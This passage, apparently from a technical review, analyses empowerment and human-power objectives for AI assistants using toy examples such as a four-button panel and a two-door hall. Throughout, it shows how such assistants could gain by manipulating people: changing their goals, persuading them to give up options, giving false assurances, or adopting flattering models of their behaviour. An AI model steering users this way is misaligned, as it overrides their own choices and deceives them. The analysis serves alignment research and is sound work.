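Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues that shows how much the horizon can matter. In a grid world, a large reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel, but the assistant never knew where the reward was. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it moved out of the way so that another agent could enter the tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the agent's path, because the agent would have had few options inside the tunnel.

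We can extend the two-door example in the same way. Let the single exit behind door 1 lead to a courtyard with 64 exits, worth 6 bits, and let every exit behind door 2 lead to a room with only one way out. Over three steps, the expected total is

$$1 + 3q + 6(1-q) = 7 - 3q \text{ bits.}$$

The total is now 6.4 bits if the assistant leaves her alone and 4.3 bits if it persuades her to prefer door 2. An assistant with a three-step horizon would therefore avoid a mistake that one with a two-step horizon would make. This supports Cannell's argument for commitments that open up more options later, such as years spent training for a profession. But the longer horizon only reverses the incentive. The assistant would now do best to persuade her to choose door 1 every time, even when she wants door 2.

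Cannell accepts that a machine of this kind would influence people. He describes "using some clever words to influence humans towards greater future empowerment" as an easy gain, and expects any changes the machine makes to people's minds to be in their long-term interest. In the hall, such words move $q$ from 0.2 to 0.9.

Commenters on the post objected that we also want things that use options up. Charlie Steiner argued that the machine would have a person accumulate resources and never spend them. Another commenter cited tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean, protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and the hovering copilot. Cannell answered that Lunar Lander is too short a game for his argument to apply. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead of her, landing safely would be the way to keep her options open. He also suggested that many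 apparent sacrifices exchange one kind of power for another, as when the submarine tourist spends money but gains a story that raises her social standing.

The answer about Lunar Lander is plausible, since a crash would end all her options. But a long horizon favours keeping options open only if the thing she would give them up for is brief. Suppose dinner with her friends is worth $v$ to her, and the extra exits are worth $w$ on each of the following $N$ days. The exits are worth more in total once $Nw$ exceeds $v$, which happens eventually however good the dinner is. If door 1 instead leads to a marriage or a vocation, that may also be worth $v$ on each of the $N$ days. The comparison is then between $Nv$ and $Nw$, so $N$ cancels out and planning further ahead gives no reason to prefer the exits. The better choice depends on how much she cares about each, which empowerment does not measure.

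Cannell concedes that an assistant maximising long-run empowerment favours saving over spending. He suggests lowering its discount factor to match people's impatience, or using a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The first remedy only shrinks the incentive at the two doors, as the formula $1 + 3\gamma q$ shows. The second again requires inferring what she wants, though this may be easier, since Cannell thinks short-term wants are much easier to model than long-term ones.

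Suppose the assistant does learn this, and receives an additional reward worth $v$ bits whenever she ends up in the room she wanted. If it leaves her alone, its total is $1.6 + v$. If it persuades her to take door 2 nine times in ten without changing what she wants, its total is at most $3.7 + 0.3v$. Leaving her alone gives the higher total if $v$ is greater than 3, so a large enough $v$ discourages this kind of steering. But no value of $v$ discourages changing what she wants. If the assistant gets her to *want* door 2 nine times in ten, she still always gets the room she wants, and the total is $3.7 + v$, which is 2.1 bits more than leaving her alone.

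Someone raised the same worry in a reply, that a machine might make a person hungrier for power so that she will acquire more of it. Cannell answered that a machine more capable than she is could obtain the wealth for her more effectively than by changing her. The table gives this some support, because adding seven exits behind door 1 yields 4 bits, more than the 3.7 from persuasion, and removes any further reason to influence her choice between the doors. Whether an assistant would do this depends on the resources needed to build the exits and to hold the conversation. It also cannot add exits when giving up the alternatives is part of what she is choosing, as when she makes a binding promise.

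## Myers et al.: mutual information under the human's own policy

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues train an assistant to maximise *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and the results of those actions. The proof for capacity does not apply here because this score depends on $p(x)$, the distribution of the person's actions. An assistant can change the score by influencing which actions the person chooses.

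### Replacing the maximum with her own behaviour

Myers and colleagues measure how much the person's current action $a^H_t$ reveals about a later state $s^+$, given the current state $s_t$. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead, and the average number grows as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. They then add up the discounted scores of the states she passes through:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

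Here $\pi_H$ is the policy the human actually follows and $\pi_R$ is the assistant's policy. Training optimizes $\pi_R$, but the formula does not maximize over $\pi_H$.

Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum partly because an assistant can collect examples of what the person does, but not of what she would do under some other, more influential policy. They also wanted to help her reach the states she is aiming for rather than every possible state. Suppose somebody adds 96 buttons to the panel, each ringing a different bell. Her capacity rises from 2 bits to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, but her effective empowerment stays at 1.357 bits if she never presses the new buttons.

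Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the capacity *potential empowerment* to distinguish it from *effective empowerment*, and credit Capdepuy with the distinction. In their example, a hiker who stays on a mountain peak, from which many trails lead down, has high potential empowerment, while one who walks down the different trails has high effective empowerment. A hiker who took the same trail every day would have no effective empowerment, even if it was the trail she liked best.

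### Estimating the score from experience

Computing this information directly would require the probability of every later state after every action. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to produce three vectors. The first represents the current state and both agents' actions, the second represents the current state and only the assistant's action, and the third represents a later state. The networks learn by *contrastive* training to match each situation with the state that followed it, out of a batch of alternatives.

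After training, the inner product of the first and third vectors indicates how likely the later state is given her action. The inner product of the second and third indicates how likely it is if her action is unknown. Subtracting one from the other gives, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}.$$

The average of this quantity is the mutual information, so the assistant can use it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

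On the four-button panel, the assistant's reward is $\log_2(1/0.7) \approx 0.51$ bits when she presses A, her usual choice, and $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.32$ bits, more than six times as much, when she presses any other button. The average is 1.357 bits.

### Results in two games

Myers and colleagues first tested the method in the block world from AvE, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, their assistant learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did as well. In the harder versions, it earned significantly more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. An assistant that took whichever action maximized effective empowerment at the next step did far worse than one that planned ahead with a discount factor of 0.9.

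They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated human was a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour (behavioural cloning). The assistant worked from images of the kitchen. The table shows the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
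| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method performed best in all three kitchens, but the comparison methods were weak. Random actions beat AvE in all three and reward inference in two. The new method outperformed random actions by 21%, 40% and 32%. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. The assistant seems to follow the human's lead here, but the human was simulated and could not be persuaded of anything, so the experiments are not evidence about persuasion.

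### A bound on the person's reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the score to what the person gets out of the interaction. Suppose that she has a reward function $R$ and chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the reward she can expect after that action. The number $\beta$ says how reliably she picks the better actions. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be her expected reward, averaged over the reward functions she might have. Then, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

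$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}.$$

For a given $\beta$, a high score therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The theorem also assumes that the possible reward functions are spread uniformly over all ways of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states, and that she can reach every state given enough time.

The proof relies on a long time horizon. In a world where every state stays reachable, the direct effect of a single action eventually fades. The human's action still carries information about the distant future because it reveals something about her reward function, which guides everything she does later. It can reveal much only if she clearly favours some actions over others, and a person of this kind does so only if those actions are worth considerably more to her.

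The theorem does not extend to short horizons. If $\beta$ is almost zero, a person at the panel presses buttons almost at random. Her presses carry nearly 2 bits of information about the immediate outcome, but the right-hand side of the inequality is nearly zero. The inequality can hold only once the direct effect of the press has faded, and the theorem does not give a value of $\gamma$ that is close enough to 1.

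The theorem's assumptions also exclude many cases that matter for steering. The theorem assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed, which rules out a known preference such as wanting A 70% of the time. Ji and colleagues prove a related guarantee for potential empowerment and show that it fails when some rewards are more likely than others, in which case a highly empowered state may be of no help in adapting to the reward. The theorem's proof also requires every state to stay reachable wherever the human starts, which rules out irreversible decisions. And because the theorem assumes that her reward function determines her actions, it does not apply to a person who has stopped acting on what she wants.

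### The four-button test

For the test, we take the later state to be the outcome of her single press. While the wiring is intact, effective empowerment is the entropy of her presses. After the option removal, buttons A, C and D all produce outcome A, which occurs 90% of the time, so effective empowerment is $h(0.1) \approx 0.469$ bits.

| | Effective empowerment | Capacity | How often she gets what she wants |
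|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.357 bits | 2 bits | always |
| Goal change | 1.357 bits | 2 bits | always |
| Link cut | 0 bits | 2 bits | 10% of the time |
| Option removal | 0.469 bits | 1 bit | 80% of the time |

The link cut now lowers the assistant's score more than the option removal does, which matches how badly each intervention serves her. With capacity, the order was reversed. But the goal change doesn't affect effective empowerment. Effective empowerment depends on the four probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and it stays the same when the 0.7 moves from A to B.

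What the score registers is how concentrated her choices are. If she presses her favourite button with probability $p$ and divides the rest equally, it is

$$h(p) + (1-p)\log_2 3.$$

At $p = 0.97$ this gives only 0.242 bits. A person who knows exactly what she wants and always gets it scores lower than our original user after losing two of her four outcomes. At $p = 0.7$, the score rises by about 0.028 bits for each percentage point by which the assistant weakens her preference, and it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when she presses all four buttons equally often.

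The assistant can earn 2 bits either by making her want all four outcomes equally, in which case she still always gets what she wants, or by leaving her wants alone and making her press at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split this kind of information into a part that the person's goal explains and a part that it does not. Her goal explains all of the original 1.357 bits, but none of the 2 bits when she presses at random.

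The zero after the link cut therefore depends on her always pressing the *same* button. Suppose instead that the assistant picks a button at random each time and tells her to press it, and she obeys. Her presses are spread evenly, so if the state doesn't record the instruction, the formula gives 2 bits, the highest possible score. But the trained networks also receive the assistant's current action. If that action is the instruction, it already determines which button she will press, so her press adds no information and the score is zero, the lowest possible. Myers and colleagues included the assistant's action because it helped learning in the harder grid worlds, and they note that their theory doesn't require it.

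One also cannot tell from a low score alone whether the human has lost her alternatives or stopped using them. Effective empowerment is zero after the link cut, and it would also be zero if the assistant had wired all four buttons to outcome B.

### An average and a maximum

Myers and colleagues explain their measure geometrically, representing each action as a point that stands for the distribution of futures it leads to. In Remark 3.1, they describe mutual information as the distance from the average of these points to the furthest one. That is true only when the human's policy achieves the channel capacity.

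Let $p(y)$ be the overall probability of outcome $y$, and measure the distance of action $x$ from the average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

$$D(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x p(x)\, D(x).$$

Mutual information is thus the *average* distance, weighted by how often she takes each action, which is how Ji and colleagues write it. The remark replaces this average with the maximum, $\max_x D(x)$.

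An average equals the maximum only if every action she ever takes lies at the maximum distance, say $M$. Suppose this is so, and consider any other distribution over actions, $q(x)$, which produces outcomes with probabilities $r(y)$. Its mutual information is

$$\sum_x q(x)\, D(x) - \sum_y r(y)\log_2\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The first sum is at most $M$, and the second is a divergence, so it cannot be negative. Therefore no other distribution can yield more than $M$ bits, so her own distribution already achieves the capacity. The converse also holds. If some action were further away than the average, taking it slightly more often would increase the information, so her distribution would not achieve the capacity.

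On the working panel, the distances are 0.51 bits for A and 3.32 for each other button, so the maximum is 3.32 bits, while the mutual information is 1.357. The two are equal if she presses every button a quarter of the time, when all four distances are 2 bits. If the maximum were used as the score, it would be 3.32 bits before the interventions, after the goal change, and after the option removal, so it would miss the lost options. After the link cut it would be infinite, because outcomes A, C and D never occur but unused buttons could still produce them, so it would reward the cut. The slip doesn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm averages over the actions the human takes.

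### Shuffled keys

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, faced a similar problem on the machine's side of the channel. They wanted to train interfaces to turn a user's raw signals, such as hand gestures or eye movements, into computer commands without knowing the user's goal. One candidate objective was the information the user's command carries about the next state. But shuffling the keys of a keyboard would not change this information, because each key would still produce its own character.

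The panel behaves the same way. Suppose the assistant swaps the wires behind A and B, and she keeps pressing by the labels. The score is still 1.357 bits, but she gets what she wants only when she wants C or D, which is 20% of the time. The swap changes the channel rather than steering. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of the result for goals.

Reddy and colleagues dealt with this by adding the information that the current state $s_t$ carries about her command $x_t$. The two terms combine into

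$$I(x_t; s_t) + I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = I(x_t;\, (s_t, s_{t+1})).$$

Myers et al. assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, so a good interface makes their commands easier to predict from what they see. They point out that rewarding predictability alone would be a mistake, because an interface could frustrate someone into giving the same command forever. This case resembles the link cut, and their combined score is zero in both.

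In recordings from earlier studies, covering more than 540,000 time steps, the score predicted how well people did in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. One set of Lunar Lander recordings at first showed a strong negative correlation. In those recordings, the copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, which gave her less influence on the next state but more on how the episode ended. When Reddy and colleagues measured information about the final state instead of the next state, the correlation became positive.

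They also ran a study in which 12 people steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction the interface had rotated by an unknown angle. Maximising the score produced interfaces that worked much better than random rotations. It tended to settle on a normal mouse or an exactly inverted one, which people easily get used to. The remedy therefore removes mappings that confuse people, but it can leave a mapping that consistently does the opposite of what they would expect.

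It also does not register the goal change. The panel has only one starting state, which carries no information about her press, so the added term is zero. With many starting states and reliable buttons, the combined score is the overall entropy of her commands, which stays the same if her preferences for A and B are swapped in every state.

### Completing predictable text

Ellis and colleagues apply effective empowerment to a coding assistant. Their method, Empower, starts from a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and asks a language model how likely the text after the cut is. It then selects the longest continuation for which

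$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. They train the assistant to write exactly this continuation and then stop.

The justification is that the information her next token (a word or part of one) carries about the later text cannot exceed the entropy of that token. Predictable text therefore has low effective empowerment, and an assistant that writes it takes little influence away from her. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single example, the token that actually comes next. If nobody deletes that token, it remains in the later text, so the information equals the entropy, for the same reason as on the working panel. The measure therefore reflects only how unpredictable a choice is. The wording of a comment counts as much as the choice of an algorithm if both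 are equally hard to guess.

The method needs only existing text, which Ellis and colleagues describe as written by humans. In their experiments, however, a language model wrote the training programs, one for each of 4,138 competition problems. In one simulation, another copy of that model acted as the programmer on 554 new problems. It solved 17.6% of them with an assistant trained by Empower and 7.0% with the best alternative, when both assistants were built on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

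The user study compared the trained assistant with the same model before training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. The 18 participants worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then with each assistant for 15 minutes. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
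| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 of the 18 participants. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.031. The difference in acceptance rates was also significant (p = 0.0002), although participants rejected more than 90% of suggestions. They rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which was not significant. The study is stronger evidence for the preference than for the theory behind the method, because the trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and no comparison assistant matched it in both number and length.

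### What existing text can show about steering

When the training text is already finished, the assistant's suggestions cannot change what the writer wrote, so the assistant cannot learn during training that influencing her raises its score. The method of Myers and colleagues lacks this safeguard, because its assistant learns by trial and error alongside the human and can benefit from any change in her behaviour that raises the score.

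For the same reason, existing text cannot show how people will respond to the assistant's suggestions. Ellis and colleagues assume that the writer would have accepted any suggestion that matches what she wrote. They have no examples of what happens when the assistant suggests something else.

Suppose that at some point in a program, writers working alone choose version A 70% of the time and versions B, C and D 10% each. In the simulations, $\eta$ was 0.32, so the assistant learned only continuations with a probability above about 80% and would stop before this choice. In the user study, $\eta$ was 4, which lowered the threshold to 6.25%. All four versions exceed it, so training could teach the assistant to write one of them itself.

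If the assistant always suggests A, and half of the writers who would have chosen something else accept, the share of A rises from 70% to 85%. Every writer could still have typed another version, so the assistant is steering their choices. Effective empowerment falls to 0.848 bits if it is computed from text written with the assistant, but remains 1.357 bits if it is computed from the training data.

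Other estimates from stored data have the same limitation. The baseline methods in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) measure the information carried by the actions of the policy that produced the data. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a direct method that counts how often each recorded action led to each later state, which provides no evidence about actions that nobody took.

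One could measure the steering by giving the assistant to some writers and not to others, then comparing what they write. The comparison would have to cover which versions they chose as well as the score, because effective empowerment would be 1.357 bits in both groups if the suggestions made B the 70% favourite and reduced A to 10%.

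## Heitzig, Potham and Ruiz-Serra: measures conditioned on goals

Effective empowerment does not distinguish a press that serves the person's goal from one that doesn't. Heitzig and Potham start from a *goal-conditioned policy*, a model of how she would act for each goal she might have. On the panel, this is her pressing rule, $\pi(x \mid g)$. Their measure, *individual power*, adds up how well she would attain each possible goal if she pursued it.

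### From attainment to power

In Heitzig and Potham's framework, a goal is a set of states of the world, and she attains it by reaching any state in the set. Her capability to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The expectation is over the next state $s'$, assuming that she acts as she would if she wanted $g$, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. $C$ is therefore the probability that she would attain the goal, reduced for delay. It resembles attainable utility, the value an agent could achieve for a given utility function, except that the calculation uses a model of how she really acts. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

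$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

If she can attain any of $k$ goals immediately and with certainty, her individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits, whatever the exponent $\zeta$ is.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms, which narrow it down in four steps.

1. The score may depend on how attainable the goals are, but not on which goals they are. It must rise continuously with each capability, and adding an unreachable goal must not change it. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it must not affect which one ranks higher. Together these requirements force the form $F(\sum_g f(C))$ for some increasing functions $F$ and $f$.
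2. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score, so that a choice between two certain outcomes beats a choice between two coin tosses. This makes $f$ convex.
3. Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. This leaves only $f(C) = \alpha C^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta > 1$.
4. When someone acts in two unconnected settings at once, her powers in them must add up. This makes $F$ a logarithm.

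The axioms for $C$ itself are less decisive because they leave two functions open. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest ones and describe this choice as pragmatic.

They suggest $\zeta = 2$. If $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, the score is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. With $\zeta = 2$ this is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the score for complete control. She would score −2 bits on a dead panel with four equally likely outcomes, and 0 on a panel that always produced outcome B.

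### Why capacity is lower for a perfectly rational person

In a single choice where each outcome is one goal, individual power with $\zeta = 1$ is at least as high as empowerment for a person who always chooses the action most likely to attain her goal. With the two buttons that work 90% of the time, her individual power is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9) \approx 0.848$ bits, while her empowerment is 0.531 bits.

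The proof starts with the probability of each outcome $y$ under the action most likely to produce it. Let $Z$ be the sum of these probabilities, and let $q(y)$ be each one's share of the sum. Under any action, each outcome is at most $Z$ times as likely as it is under $q$, so the action's outcome distribution diverges from $q$ by at most $\log_2 Z$ bits. Mutual information is the average divergence of her actions' outcome distributions from their overall distribution. Measuring divergence from $q$ instead cannot lower that average, so however she acts, the mutual information is at most $\log_2 Z$ bits, which is her individual power.

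The inequality can fail if she makes mistakes or follows instructions, because both lower individual power but not capacity. Heitzig and Potham conclude that empowerment in a sense describes a fully rational person.

### The four-button test

We take the four outcomes as the goals, with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting. Heitzig and Potham normally also require that the current state satisfies some goal, which keeps the score from being negative. They drop this requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment, and we drop it here. Keeping it would add 1 to every sum without changing the order of the results.

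| | Capability for A, B, C, D | Individual power | Empowerment | How often she gets what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | always |
| Goal change | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | always |
| Link cut | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 10% of the time |
| Option removal | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 80% of the time |

The score also falls when the assistant cuts the link only part of the time. Suppose that, whatever her goal, the assistant sways her to press B on half of all occasions. She then attains B with certainty and each of the other goals half the time, so her individual power is

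$$\log_2(1 + 3 \times 0.5^2) = \log_2 1.75 \approx 0.807 \text{ bits.}$$

If the assistant instead gets her to press at random, each capability is 1/4 and her individual power is −2 bits. Effective empowerment could reach its maximum in that case, but individual power doesn't reward the assistant for making an accurate person erratic.

Individual power can also distinguish some good advice from bad. Suppose an electrician swapped the wires behind A and B before she arrived, and she still follows the labels. She attains only C and D, so her individual power is 1 bit. An assistant that tells her about the swap steers her and raises her individual power to 2 bits. If the wires are in order and the assistant falsely says they were swapped, her individual power falls from 2 bits to 1. Empowerment is 2 bits in all these cases.

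Individual power doesn't register a change in a person's goal, because the formula contains her behaviour for each goal but not the probability that she holds it. The forum essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes an AI that brainwashes someone into deeply wanting to maximise paperclips, which she then does with a clever plan. Her individual power would be unchanged if she would still pursue any other goal as well as before.

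The problem would remain even if the robot also learned what she probably wants and weighted the goals accordingly, as Heitzig and Potham suggest it could. On the working panel, every capability is 1, so the weighted sum $\sum_g p(g)\,C(s,g)^2$ is 1 whatever the weights are. After the option is removed, the sum is 0.8, because she wants A or B 80% of the time. The robot could raise it to 1 by persuading her to want only A and B. The weighted sum therefore rewards the robot for changing her goals when some of them are out of reach.

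### People who make mistakes

Heitzig and Potham's model of the person can include mistakes. In one of their examples, a person orders the robot to do A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot can ask for confirmation, and it starts again if she does not confirm. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, asking once raises her capability for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it, because the extra delay outweighs the reduction in errors. A robot that maximised her empowerment would have no reason to ask, because her mistakes do not affect channel capacity.

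Another of their examples concerns the number of options. A *Boltzmann-rational* person presses each button with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the chance that it attains her goal. Higher values of $\beta$ make her more accurate. If there are $k$ working buttons, she presses the right one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, and her individual power is highest when $k$ is about

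$$\frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

For $\beta = 1$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 1.7. With four buttons, she would press the right one 47.5% of the time and have −0.15 bits of power. If the robot removed two buttons, she would press the right one 73% of the time and have 0.10 bits. Heitzig and Potham count this as an advantage over empowerment, which always gives a higher score to having more options. But it also means removing options can raise the score for someone who finds it hard to choose.

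Cutting the link can also raise individual power. If the robot gets this person to press B every time, her individual power rises from −0.15 bits to 0, although she can no longer attain three of her four goals. It rises because of the axiom that favours reliability. Before the cut, the squares of her four capabilities summed to $4 \times 0.475^2 \approx 0.90$, while a single certain outcome contributes 1. With $k$ equally attainable goals and $\zeta = 2$, a complete link cut raises the score whenever her capability for each goal is below $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is one half for four goals. A robot that could help her find the right button would raise the score far more, to as much as 2 bits. The incentive to give her orders therefore matters most when her mistakes are frequent and hard to correct.

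### The robot's model of her

The table's score of zero for the link cut assumes that the robot knows about the cut, because the robot computes individual power from its own model of her behaviour. If that model still predicts that she presses the matching button for every goal, the score remains 2 bits even though she presses B every time.

Heitzig and Potham's model can include the effects of persuasion. It describes how people adapt to the robot's past actions, which leave traces in the state of the world, rather than to its policy, which they cannot observe. To register a link cut, the state must record what the assistant said, and the model must predict that someone who has heard it will press B whatever she wants. A model in which she always chooses the best button, apart from random errors, cannot make that prediction.

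*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives a model that could represent this kind of influence. With some probability, the person follows a habit, and otherwise she makes a goal-directed choice that is more or less accurate. Both the probability and the accuracy can depend on the situation. The assistant that sways her half the time corresponds to a habit of pressing B that takes over half the time. Cutting the link completely corresponds to a habit that always takes over.

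The robot would also have to learn such a model, and her presses alone are not enough evidence. Suppose it sees her press B a hundred times in a row. She may have come to want only B, in which case her individual power could still be 2 bits. Or she may be obeying an instruction, in which case that power is 0. Her presses would be the same in both cases. The robot could ask her what she wants, but its influence may also affect her answer.

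The robot scores higher if it accepts the more flattering explanation. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, and they see wishful thinking about human behaviour as a particular danger. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, including the model.

They also expect the robot to manipulate people in some cases even if its model is accurate. Suppose two people can carry out their plans only if both keep an agreement, and each expects the other to break it. If the robot convinces each that the other is certain to keep it, both may keep it, and their power rises. The robot gains from this even if its assurances were false when it gave them. Heitzig and Potham note that such effects occur only when they raise human power as the formula measures it, and leave open whether the effects are undesirable. They suggest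 a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. This would discourage false assurances about other people, but not lies about the buttons.

The 2025 paper tested the approach in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. As in the AvE experiments, the robot could help the person only by changing her surroundings, so the test didn't show how it would use persuasion.

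### The two doors again

Heitzig and Potham's robot does not maximise her individual power in a single situation. Its objective combines the power of everyone affected, now and later. For one person, with the formula's three aversion parameters set to 1, the objective is

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-I_h(s_u)}\right].$$

Each situation she passes through adds a penalty of $2^{-I_h}$, which is 1 if she has 0 bits of power and halves with every additional bit. The robot tries to keep the expected total small, with later penalties discounted by $\gamma_r$.

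We can apply this to the hall with two doors, where door 1 leads to a room with one exit and door 2 to a room with eight. Let the nine places behind the exits be her possible goals, and suppose that she always takes the right route if the robot leaves her alone. Her power in the hall is then $\log_2 9$ bits, and the penalty is 1/9. The robot does not know which place she wants. If it treats all nine as equally likely, it expects her to choose door 2 eight times in nine. The penalty is 1/8 in the room with eight exits and 1 in the other, so the expected penalty in the next room is

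$$\frac{8}{9} \times \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{9} \times 1 = \frac{2}{9}.$$

Now suppose the robot persuades her to take door 2 whatever her goal. She can no longer reach the place behind door 1, so the penalty in the hall rises from 1/9 to 1/8. But she always enters the room with eight exits, where the penalty is also 1/8. Without discounting, the total penalty falls from 3/9 to 2/8. The places behind the exits don't affect the comparison, because her power there is the same in both cases. With discounting, the robot gains by persuading her whenever $\gamma_r$ is greater than 1/7.

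This steering lowers her individual power in the hall, although it does not change her empowerment there. But the loss is smaller than the gain in the next room, so a robot that gives much weight to the future still has a reason to persuade her.

### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between her goal $G$ and the trajectory $\xi$, the series of states that follows:

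$$I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, so the formula gives the average number of bits an observer learns about her goal from the events. It requires a *prior*, the probabilities the observer gives to the goals beforehand. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix the prior before the interaction and normally make it uniform. On the working panel, the outcome reveals her goal completely, so goal revelation is 2 bits with a uniform prior. If the observer used her actual wants as the prior, goal revelation would be 1.357 bits both before and after the goal change.

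Their main theorem puts the quantities in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The term on the right is empowerment, in the closed-loop form that lets her react to events. Next to it is the directed information from her actual actions to the trajectory. The term on the left is a floor that depends only on individual power and the number of goals $N$. With $e = 1 - 2^{I_h(s)}/N$, it is

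$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2(N-1),$$

or zero if $e$ is above $(N-1)/N$.

Suppose no trajectory satisfies more than one goal. An observer can then guess that the human wanted whichever goal she attained. With a uniform prior, his chance of being right is at least her average capability, which is at least $2^{I_h}/N$, so he is wrong with probability at most $e$. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain an observer can remain about her goal if he rarely guesses wrong, and it gives the formula for the floor $B$.

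**Revelation and directed information.** Her goal can affect events only through her actions, because the channel does not depend on her goal. The directed information is exactly the sum of goal revelation and a non-negative remainder, $I(A \to \xi \mid G, s)$, which comes from randomness in her actions that her goal does not explain.

Ordinary mutual information would not be enough for this step when she can react to events. Suppose the states are pure noise, and her only action is to report whether the first state matched her goal. The states alone reveal nothing about her goal, but combined with her report they reveal something about it. The usual theorem about causal chains assumes that the states add no information about her goal once her actions are known, which is false here.

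**Directed information and capacity.** Her actual behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximum that defines capacity.

With a uniform prior, the panel gives these values in bits:

| | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swayed to B half the time | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 2 |
| Link cut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
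| Option removal | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

In the third row, 0.75 bits of the directed information come from the unpredictability of the assistant's influence and reveal nothing about her goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also separate two reasons a goal may stay hidden. *Aliasing* occurs when she behaves the same way for different goals, and *ambiguity* occurs when different behaviour leads to the same events. The link cut leaves all 2 bits of the goal hidden through aliasing. The option removal leaves 1.19 bits hidden through ambiguity, because she still presses different buttons. Separating the two distinguishes a person who has lost her alternatives from one who has stopped using them, which effective empowerment could not do. It works less well for partial steering. If the assistant sways her half the time, her pattern of behaviour still differs slightly between goals, so the whole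 loss counts as ambiguity.

### A toggle board that nobody wants

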